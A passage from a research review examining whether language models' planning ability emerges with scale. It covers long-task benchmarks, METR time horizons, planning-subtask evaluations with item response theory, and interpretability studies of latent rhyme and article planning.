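Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a test in which the model has nothing to plan, because it is given each step and all the information it needs. The prompt contains a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. If "chair" is 12 and "river" is −40, the correct total is 12 after "chair" and −28 after "river".

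The tests covered Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, at first without having them write out their reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first word. But even the best model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

Larger models lasted for considerably more turns. Sinha and colleagues had at most four sizes per family, too few to fit a reliable curve, but the gains didn't seem to be shrinking. Small differences in accuracy matter a great deal here. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent and permanent, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success is

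H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, that rises to about 693 steps. A one-step test would show this improvement as a gain of less than one percentage point, while a test of long tasks would show a tenfold increase in the number of steps the model can complete.

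A larger model can score much higher than a smaller one on a long task even if both have the same plan, because the larger one follows it more reliably. In that case, the higher score isn't evidence that the larger model is better at breaking down an instruction, so it doesn't support the claim that planning emerges with size.

Accuracy also fell as the turns went on, even when only the latest update had to be right. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, making a chosen share of them wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. The more mistakes they added, the further accuracy fell. They call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model is more likely to make mistakes when its earlier answers contain them.

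Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled the long text almost perfectly when the record of earlier answers was correct, but mistakes in it still affected them. Asking a model to check its own answers didn't fully solve the problem. Qwen3's reasoning versions were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Hiding the earlier turns from ordinary models also helped, so the visible mistakes were probably the cause.

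Self-conditioning begins only after a model's first mistake, so it can't explain a collapse on a test where one mistake fails the whole task. It matters more for an agent, a model that acts repeatedly and sees the results, because an agent could in principle notice an error and repair it.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed six at most, although Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters. DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100 with reasoning, and size can't account for its lead over DeepSeek-V3 because the two are about the same size. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. But adding numbers is an unusually simple step, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world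 tasks.

### One box in a corridor

Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, is normally hard to plan because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026), in *SokoBench*, removed almost all of that difficulty. Their maps are straight corridors with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between. The only solution is to keep moving in the same direction until the box reaches the goal.

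Three reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-oss, had eight attempts at each map. The maps were corridors of 5 to 100 squares in four orientations. Performance fell consistently once the solution needed more than about 25 moves.

Monti and colleagues think the models failed mainly because they miscounted the squares. That is a simpler explanation than the "fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity" they also suggest. A model that answers "right" 59 times instead of 60 has understood the puzzle and chosen the correct plan. A general limit of about 25 moves would also be hard to reconcile with the valid plan of more than 1,700 steps that GPT-5 wrote for a lift.

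The scoring was also strict about counting, since a solution had to match the correct one exactly. A second measure gave partial credit to solutions that stopped too early, but a solution with one move too many still scored zero. The models also made errors that weren't about counting. Some solutions put the player on the goal square as if the box weren't there, and in long corridors the models often repeated the same reasoning until they reached the output limit.

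The researchers then gave GPT-5-mini access to a conventional planner. The model described the corridor in PDDL, using rules that a person had written, and the planner found the moves. Accuracy improved only modestly, although the planner should have almost eliminated the difficulty if it had been in planning. The model made formal errors in 7 of 320 runs. More often, it wrote a valid description of the wrong corridor, and the planner solved that one correctly. Vertical corridors, which put each square on a new line of text, were especially difficult.

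SokoBench and the running-total task both show that a model can fail a long task that requires almost no planning. But the causes differ. Sinha and colleagues gave their models everything they needed for the running totals in words, while Monti and colleagues' models also had to read a map, so a low score in SokoBench may come from misreading the map before the first move.

### Hours of work

Software tasks are closer to the original claim, because an agent receives a written task and has to decide which files to read, what to change and when to stop. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced a measure of how long a task models can complete, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The horizon is how long people with relevant skills typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a one-hour horizon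 may finish such a task in minutes or take longer than a person would.

To estimate it, METR has people and models attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the models' results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%. The original set had 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months.

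METR updated its measurements in November 2026, adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented tests of public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

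Models have made less progress on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America also reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations models designed for them useful. Designing an evaluation leaves much more of the plan to the model than fixing a program to pass a given test.

The trend is better established than the exact number of hours. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that treating the human times differently changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically too high or too low.

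Equal multiples of the time horizon may not reflect equal gains in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improves gradually could show a sudden rise in its time horizon when it reaches a range of task lengths that are about equally hard.

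### A constant rate of failure

It may seem odd that an agent can do eight hours of work but not sixteen, since sixteen hours could be two eight-hour tasks in a row. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

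success rate = 2^(−t/h)

The time horizon h is the half-life. An agent with a half-life of eight hours succeeds on 50% of eight-hour tasks and 25% of sixteen-hour tasks, because it has to get through both eight-hour halves of the longer task.

The model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to complete them more reliably. The horizon for 80% success should be about a third of the horizon for 50%, and the horizon for 99% about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15. If the same rule held for an agent with a 50% horizon of 24 hours, the agent would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 21 minutes or less.

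Ord thought the fit suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any of them is fatal, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. People did better than a constant failure rate predicts, succeeding on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks. Ord gives the prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but the formula gives 0.4%, so people exceeded the prediction by even more than the essay suggests. They may be better at correcting mistakes, or the figures may combine people of different abilities.

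Ord has since changed position. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes a 2026 statement in which Ord says that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate and that the rate declines as a task goes on. If so, the early part of a task, where the agent chooses its approach, could be the riskiest.

Zhao shows that METR's curves can't establish this. If half of all tasks had a half-life of 15 minutes and the other half 4 hours, and the failure rate within each task never changed, the average success rate would be 45% for one-hour tasks and 36% for two-hour tasks. Someone who extrapolated from the one-hour tasks at a single constant rate would predict only 20% for the two-hour tasks. The average is higher because few of the successes at that length come from the difficult tasks, but someone might wrongly conclude that agents fail less often as they go on. Ord had mentioned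 this possibility in a 2025 footnote. The same curve could even come from agents whose risk of failure rises during each task.

Running each task several times shows whether failures are concentrated in particular tasks, but it doesn't test the assumption that the first hours of a long task are as hard as a short task of the same length. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next step. Zhao gave the model the formula and all the numbers, so it didn't have to work out a plan.

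Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there. When the same chain continued to step 48, the model got those 24 steps right in only 573 of 800. gpt-oss-20b did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to have caused most of the drop for Qwen3 and about half for gpt-oss-20b.

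The steps had become harder just because they were part of a longer task, much as seems to have happened in the Tower of Hanoi. So even if the success rate falls faster than compounding mistakes alone would cause, that doesn't prove that planning has failed.

### Better plans, fewer slips or better recovery

Planning does sometimes break down in long tasks. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) examines agents in environments with fixed, fully known rules. Agents that chose the step that looked best at the time tended to make a short-sighted choice early and rarely recovered. Agents that compared where different sequences of steps would lead stayed on a correct path longer and recovered more often. Looking ahead changes which steps an agent chooses, so the improvement is hard to explain as more careful execution of the same plan.

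*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) separates agents' planning errors from their execution errors. An agent repairing a database makes a planning error if it deletes the backups too early, which may make every later step useless. An execution error is a mistake in a single action, such as typing the wrong command while following a sensible plan. Either can ruin the whole task and lead to the same final score.

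A time horizon combines both kinds of error with the agent's ability to repair them. Suppose an agent has the right plan with probability q, makes a mistake on each step with probability e and repairs a share r of its mistakes. For a task of n steps,

success rate = q(1 − e(1 − r))^n

The numbers in the next table are invented, but they show how different improvements can have nearly the same effect.

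| Agent | Right plan | Mistakes per step | Mistakes repaired | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 2% | none | 17 |
| Better planning | 100% | 2% | none | 34 |
| Fewer mistakes | 70% | 1% | none | 33 |
| Better recovery | 70% | 2% | half | 33 |

Each improvement roughly doubles the horizon. The second agent would stand out on short tasks, completing 96% of two-step tasks while the others would complete less than 70%. But it would stand out only because the example assumes that planning is equally hard at every length. Real tasks probably need better plans as they get longer, and then the curve of success against task length no longer separates the effects of planning and execution.

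The growth in METR's horizons is therefore strong evidence that agents complete longer tasks. It doesn't by itself show that models have become better at turning an instruction into steps, because any of the three improvements, or greater knowledge of software, could have caused it. Sinha and colleagues' test isolates execution because it gives the model the plan. River crossings with few safe sequences come closest to isolating planning, since they are too short for many execution errors.

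Researchers could apply the same idea to METR's tasks. They could give an agent an expert's plan and measure how much its time horizon grows. They could also give the agent's own plan to a skilled person and see whether it works. A large gain in the first test would mean that planning had been holding the agent back. If the gain was small and skilled people succeeded with the agent's plans, execution would be the problem.

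## Which parts of planning improve with model size

Planning has several parts. For example, planning a car ferry's trips requires knowing what the ferry can do now, what each action would change, and what must happen before the last car arrives. Larger models may be better at some of these than at others, and a score for the whole plan would not show the difference.

### Eight questions about a plan

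*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) breaks planning into eight subtasks and tests each with 130 questions, for a total of 1,040 questions based on 13 kinds of puzzle. Models write their own answers, and a program checks them.

In one puzzle, a ferry carries one car at a time between two ports. In one question about it, the ferry is at the first port with a car on board, and the model must list every action possible at that point. The only two are unloading the car and sailing to the other port, because the ferry is full and can't load another car. A model that leaves out one of these actions or adds a third scores zero.

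In another subtask, the model has to name a landmark, a fact that must become true at some point in every valid plan but is neither true at the start nor part of the goal. Suppose the ferry is at the second port with one car on board, and a different car has to get from the first port to the second. There are then at least three correct answers: the ferry is empty, the ferry is at the first port, or the other car is on board.

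The next table shows the percentage of correct answers Kokel and colleagues report for six models. The gpt-oss models are OpenAI reasoning models with downloadable weights.

| Subtask | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Llama 3.1, 405 billion | gpt-oss, 20 billion | gpt-oss, 120 billion | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every action allowed now | 0 | 12 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 44 |
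| State what an action changes | 40 | 65 | 74 | 72 | 79 | 89 |
| Find the first impossible step in a plan | 13 | 20 | 48 | 14 | 70 | 26 |
| Remove unnecessary steps | 22 | 44 | 59 | 14 | 5 | 46 |
| Choose an action that brings the goal closer | 25 | 42 | 48 | 62 | 78 | 80 |
| Name a fact that can never become true | 33 | 28 | 26 | 50 | 68 | 66 |
| Name an action that can never become possible | 0 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 12 |
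| Name a landmark | 6 | 20 | 15 | 47 | 49 | 56 |

Larger Llama models were much better at stating what an action changes and at finding the step where a plan fails, but no better at naming a fact that can never become true. Scores on that last subtask fell from 33% to 26% with size, though this may be chance, because each subtask has 130 questions and a score can be off by 8 or 9 points. The larger gpt-oss model beat the smaller one by 18 points on the same subtask, so the Llama pattern doesn't hold for all models. Even the smaller gpt-oss model did far better than the largest Llama on unreachable facts and landmarks, which suggests that training for reasoning mattered more than size.

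Some low scores are partly due to how answers were marked. When Kokel and colleagues gave partial credit for listing allowed actions, o1-preview's score rose from 44% to 57%, and the open model Mixtral 8x22B's from 10% to 38%. They also limited the gpt-oss models to 4,000 tokens and the other models to 1,000, which may have cut some reasoning short.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

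Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, asked whether the scores are uneven because planning involves several abilities or because some subtasks are harder tests of a single ability. They tested five Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, two Gemma 4 models (2 and 4 billion) and two Granite 3.3 models from IBM (2 and 8 billion).

The researchers tested nine models in three conditions: answering directly, writing a chain of thought, and acting as an agent that kept notes in files. These notes recorded, for example, which situations the agent still had to explore, which it had already visited and which were dead ends. The researchers treated the 27 model-condition pairs like 27 people taking the same exam.

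They analysed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing. A raw exam score mixes how able the person is with how hard the questions are. Item response theory estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form,

chance of a correct answer = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to 88% if ability is 2 points higher than difficulty, and falls to 12% if ability is 2 points lower. Nobody can observe θ or b directly, so a program searches for the values that best fit all the answers.

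If a question requires two abilities, the formula can multiply two such chances:

chance of a correct answer = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Suppose a model is 2 points above a question's difficulty on the first ability and 2 points below it on the second. Its chance of answering correctly is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 11%. Raising the first ability by another 2 points increases this to only 12%, so strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared this product with a formula that adds the abilities, which is meant to let one offset the other.

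### The case for two abilities

The researchers hid some of the answers, fitted each formula to the rest and measured how well it predicted the hidden ones. They also calculated the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), which fall as the fit improves and rise with each extra parameter. Lower is better in every column except accuracy.

| Formula | Error on hidden answers | Accuracy on hidden answers | AIC | BIC |
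|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ability | 0.357 | 84.7% | 21,245 | 21,460 |
| Two, added | 0.353 | 84.7% | 23,033 | 23,462 |
| Two, multiplied | 0.325 | 86.1% | 20,978 | 21,408 |
| Three, multiplied | 0.321 | 86.2% | 22,824 | 23,468 |
| Four, multiplied | 0.319 | 86.3% | 24,773 | 25,632 |

Multiplying two abilities gave the lowest AIC and BIC. Third and fourth abilities improved the predictions only slightly.

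Huang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish two abilities. Operational reasoning means judging which actions are possible and what they change, and structural enumeration means working out what is reachable or unavoidable across all the situations a puzzle allows. Estimated operational ability rose strongly with the logarithm of model size, with a coefficient of +4.34, compared with +0.07 for structural ability. Relative to direct answers, chain of thought raised operational ability by 1.81 points but lowered structural ability by 0.39. The agent's files raised operational ability by 1.97 points and lowered structural ability by 1.19.

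These are estimates of underlying abilities, and the scores follow a different pattern. With chain of thought, the largest Qwen3.5 model named an unreachable fact 57% of the time and a landmark 54%. The average for the tested models was about 29% on each, so stronger models did better on these subtasks. The product formula can attribute this improvement to operational ability, because every question requires some of both abilities.

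The names "operational" and "structural" also fit the subtasks imperfectly. Listing every allowed action is the hardest subtask on the operational scale, but it is also harder on the structural scale than naming landmarks or unreachable facts. The structural ability may therefore involve producing complete and correct answers as much as understanding the whole puzzle.

### Recognising an answer and producing one

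The answer format made a large difference. The next table compares percentages for written, multiple-choice and yes-or-no versions of the same subtasks.

| Subtask | Written answer | Four options | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the first impossible step | 46 | 49 | 71 |
| State what an action changes | 46 | 83 | 85 |
| Name an unreachable fact | 29 | 72 | 75 |
| Name a landmark | 25 | 77 | 77 |
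| List every allowed action | 16 | 79 | 82 |
| Name an impossible action | 3 | 66 | 63 |

Guessing accounts for part of the gap, since it would give 50% on yes-or-no questions and 25% on questions with four options. But models that almost never produced an impossible action when asked for one could identify one among four options 66% of the time, so they evidently had some of the knowledge they needed.

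Huang, Zhang and colleagues tried to bring out more planning ability with prompts aimed at particular subtasks, but these did not consistently improve on a general chain-of-thought prompt. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, to tell valid proposed answers from invalid ones. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models' own judgements, so the models' internal states contained some information that their judgements did not use.

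The probe scored 88% on what an action changes, 71% on unreachable facts, and only about 58% on landmarks and impossible actions. The researchers infer that the models may largely lack structural ability, rather than have it and fail to express it. This is plausible, but a simple probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form.

In another test, the researchers gave the largest Qwen3.5 model a complete list of the facts that could become true, and its score on unreachable facts rose from 55% to 70%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, it scored 35%, mostly because its programs described the puzzle incorrectly or searched it wrongly. They conclude that the model can read such a list but can't produce one.

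That conclusion rests mainly on one subtask. Complete information of this kind barely changed the landmark score (52%, compared with 54% for ordinary chain of thought) and raised the score on impossible actions only from 7% to 10%. Letting the model analyse its earlier failures raised the landmark score to 65%, so a structural subtask can also improve with help that doesn't include a list.

### Weak points in the statistics

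The evidence for two abilities is weaker than the table suggests. BIC's penalty for each parameter grows with the logarithm of the sample size, and the published values correspond to a sample of 9, the number of models. With a sample of 10 or more, BIC would favour the one-ability formula. If the sample were all 27 model-condition pairs, it would do so by more than 1,100 points. AIC doesn't depend on sample size and still favours two abilities, as do the predictions of hidden answers. But the formula had been fitted to other answers from the same models and questions, so those predictions don't test whether it would predict a new model's answers.

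The comparison with added abilities is also uninformative. The published formula uses the two abilities only as a sum, θ₁ + θ₂, which is a single number. It can therefore make only the predictions that the one-ability version can make, so it is unsurprising that it did not improve much on that version. A fair test would let each question depend more on one ability than on the other.

A more flexible one-ability formula might also have done better. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a widely used version that also estimates how sharply each question separates strong respondents from weak ones. Huang, Zhang and colleagues assumed every question separates them equally sharply. If scores on some questions barely rise with ability, their method may need a second ability to fit those scores.

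The sample also limits what we can conclude from the size coefficients. The 27 pairs come from nine models, and only Qwen3.5 has more than two sizes. The researchers later added a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8, but nothing larger. They give no margins of error for the coefficients and say that the coefficients do not estimate the causal effect of adding parameters.

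Finally, some questions were so hard that a real improvement might not show in the scores. On the quarter of questions with the highest structural difficulty, the largest Qwen3.5 model scored 5.5% with chain of thought and 1% as an agent.

The subtask about impossible actions is the extreme case, and its questions can be odd. In one question about a ferry, the expected answer is to sail from a port to the same port. Of o1-preview's 16 correct answers in the study by Kokel and colleagues, nine were "None" and four relied on the fact that a block can't be stacked on or unstacked from itself. Failing to think of such an action is weak evidence that a model can't work out what is reachable.

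### Stronger models

*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tested similar skills in much stronger models. Its puzzles are Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places when a transition fires. Firing removes tokens from the places that feed the transition and adds tokens to others, so a transition can fire only if the places that feed it hold enough tokens. In one task, the model must decide whether a transition can ever fire. In another, it must count the different arrangements of tokens possible within three firings, which directly tests enumeration.

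The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the highest reasoning setting tested for each model. Guessing would give 50% on the first task and almost 0% on the second.

| Model | Can it ever fire? Easy | Can it ever fire? Hard | Count arrangements, easy | Count arrangements, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 51.5 | 48.5 | 13.8 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.5 | 46.5 | 64.8 | 22.2 |
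| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85.5 | 63.0 | 89.8 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5 | 91.0 | 98.2 | 86.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 | 90.5 | 95.5 | 72.2 |

Gemma 4, only slightly larger than the largest model in the two-ability study, scored at chance on the first task and close to zero on hard counting questions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did well on both. Huang, Zhang and colleagues found that structural ability did not improve with model size. This may well be true of open models of up to about 30 billion parameters, but the results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 show that it is not a general limit of language models.

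GPT-5.6 Sol also did better with more reasoning, scoring 12.8% on the hard counting questions at its medium setting and 86.2% at its highest. Koussios and colleagues don't give the sizes of the GPT-5.6 models, so the improvement from Luna to Sol can't be attributed to scale.

The results support a general ability with some specialisation. Models that did well on one task usually did well on the others, but their strengths differed more as the questions got harder. A single component accounted for 92% of the variation in models' scores across the easy tasks and 79% across the hard ones.

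Success on complete planning tasks, such as Gemini 3 Flash's near-perfect PlanBench scores in the study by La Malfa and colleagues, doesn't contradict the two-ability study. Gemini may have the structural ability that the smaller models lacked, or the tasks may not have required much of it. Planning requires finding only one route to the goal, while identifying an unreachable fact requires ruling out every route to it. Any valid plan for the ferry also passes through all the landmarks, whether or not the model can name them.

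## Evidence of planning inside the model

Most tests of planning judge a model by what it writes, which often doesn't show whether it planned its answer or recalled a familiar routine. The model's own explanation can't settle the question, because it may not match what the model did. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. It answered 95 and explained that it had carried the 1, but they found that one process inside the model had estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. Researchers therefore examine a model's internal activity, change part of it and see whether the answer changes.

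### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Since a language model writes one token at a time, it might look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. It might also choose "rabbit" first and write a line that leads to it.

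At each token, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to one idea. Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate part of the model with 30 million features. Each feature becomes active only when something particular comes up, such as rabbits or words that rhyme with "it". Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. In an intervention, they strengthen or suppress a feature while the model is running. If the output changes as researchers would expect from the label, the feature was helping to produce that output.

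Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote about a powerful habit instead. The middle of the line changed too, because the "rabbit" features had also been activating features for comparisons, which led to "like a". The researchers could also make the model end the line with "green" by adding a feature for that word from another poem. They tried adding the feature at each token of the prompt in turn, and it worked only at the line break.

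They then added "rabbit" or "green" in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. One of the lines they list as a success ends in "hare" rather than "rabbit", so they may have counted some near misses.

This is strong evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme, but weaker evidence of how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or the second network may have lacked the features needed to show a plan. They also say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their published examples from these successes.

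A newer and more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, shows the same behaviour on this couplet. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of the model to describe the model's internal state in English and another to turn that description back into an internal state. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, replacing the rabbit, habit and carrot with a mouse, house and cheese, and shifted the model's internal state to match. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

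The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. The descriptions can also contain invented details, so the successful edit is better evidence than the description. The original couplet had been online since March 2025, so Opus 4.6 may have seen it in training.

### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turn the idea behind the rhyme experiment into a definition. A model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

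1. **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later on, and not just as the very next token.
2. **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write text that prepares for it.

A model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning, but the model would write "is" whichever city came next, so it did not choose that word to prepare for Austin.

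Many earlier studies relied on decoding, in which researchers train a probe to predict a later word from the model's current internal state. Hanna and Ameisen argue that this isn't enough to show planning. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could easily predict the later numbers, even though the model doesn't need to plan ahead to continue the sequence. A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. The same caution applies to the probe that Huang, Zhang and colleagues used on planning questions.

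Hanna and Ameisen tested for planning by giving models the first sentence of a children's story and asking for a second that introduced a new animal. A probe trained on the internal state at the end of the prompt could predict fairly well which of four common animals Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters would choose. The researchers then replaced that state, in every layer, with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the model had been relying on the information the probe used, the animal should have changed to match. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases for every model they tested, and usually the animal didn't change at all.

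The text before the animal's name didn't look like preparation for it either. One model wrote that "a small, curious fox" had run into a garage, but that description fits many other animals.

### Why a model writes "an"

Hanna and Ameisen ran a simple test of both conditions using the English words "a" and "an". A model is given one completed example, "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", and then has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose the correct article, it needs to represent, at least roughly, the word that will follow the article, "accountant".

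Researchers traced the features that lead Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters to choose "an" before "accountant". The words "financial records" activate features related to accounting, which activate others that make the word "accountant" more likely. These then activate features that favour "an". The model's representation of the later word therefore affects the word before it.

The test has 458 descriptions of professions and objects, and 353 of the answers need "a". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so the researchers scored the two articles separately. All five models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, got more than 80% of the "a" cases right. In the "an" cases, the two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a". The 4 and 8 billion parameter models did progressively better, and the 14 billion parameter model was right more than 80%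 of the time.

When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, even the small models often produced the intended word, so a lack of vocabulary alone doesn't explain their failure. A similar test gives clearer evidence. A model has to complete text such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the correct continuation is "is 1". Small models produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, but the result didn't influence the verb, which they had to write first.

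To check that the features mattered, the researchers switched off those for the planned word in cases where a model had correctly written "an", which made the model less likely to write it. Where a model had failed, they strengthened these features to five times their normal level. This greatly improved performance on "an", including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Strengthening random features did not help.

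Hanna and Ameisen also considered a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" features might favour "an" directly because the two words often occur together. When they strengthened those features but froze all the others, the effect was much weaker, so most of the influence must have passed through later features. They also think it is unlikely that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit, because the much less common phrase "is 1 dog left" shows the same pattern.

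The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters seem to have a planning mechanism but not to use it reliably. Many planning features were active when these models correctly wrote "an", and far fewer were active when they didn't. The two smallest models rarely had any active, while the largest had many whether or not it wrote "an" correctly.

### Little planning in couplets

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the same models plan further ahead by giving them the first lines of 985 rhyming couplets and having them write the second. The largest model's lines rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% counting pairs that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page".

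But the models seem to rhyme differently from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They begin the second line with little planning. As they approach its end, features for being near the end of a line become active and make the models attend to the end of the first line, where they pick up the sound to match. They can therefore rhyme without choosing a word in advance.

At the end of the first line, the researchers then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and the words before it changed too, which satisfies the forward condition.

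The backward condition requires the new words to prepare for the new rhyme. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the altered line, then had the model complete each line while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme equally often in both cases, so the altered line didn't seem to prepare for it any better. However, the steering may have been strong enough to hide a small difference.

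The researchers did find hints of planning over two or three words. In some couplets, a feature for "night" became active shortly before the model wrote "in the night". Strengthening that feature in an unrelated children's story could make the model write that a girl "saw a cat in the night". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of such attempts produced a coherent sentence that led up to the word and included it.

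### A jump or a slope

The scores for "an" stay flat between the two smallest models and then rise gradually. Testing only those two would not have predicted the largest model's success, so the result partly fits Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence. The rise looks more sudden in the test with "is" and "are", where the 4-billion-parameter model scored just below chance on "is" and the 8-billion-parameter model was always right.

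The scoring may make the rises for "an" and "is" look steeper than they are. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about all-or-nothing metrics applies here, since a model scores zero on "an" until that word becomes more likely than "a". The features suggest more gradual development, as they are almost absent in the smallest models, sometimes active in the middle ones and common in the largest. With only one model at each of five sizes, the evidence favours a gradual rise for "an" but can't settle whether the rise for "is" is gradual or sudden.

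Training matters as well as size. Hanna and Ameisen also tested base versions of the models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. These were slightly better than the instruction-trained versions at choosing "an", but no base model up to 14 billion parameters became reliable at choosing "is". They suggest that choosing "an" is closer to ordinary text, while choosing "is" involves arithmetic, which instruction training emphasises.

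They also suggest why planning might appear late. It is hard to learn, so a model may first exhaust simpler ways of improving its predictions. Ordinary training also puts little pressure on the model to plan, because it always predicts the next word from the correct preceding text. If it wrongly predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an" before it has to predict "accountant". Reinforcement learning could create more pressure to plan, since the model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

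### Different results across model families

The carrot couplet gave a different result in Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) count a feature as planning if it represents a later word and suppressing it changes the next word, changes at least one word in between, and removes the later word from the output. Gemma completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature met these conditions. The model seems to have improvised, combining features for the rhyme sound and for "had to" only at the last word.

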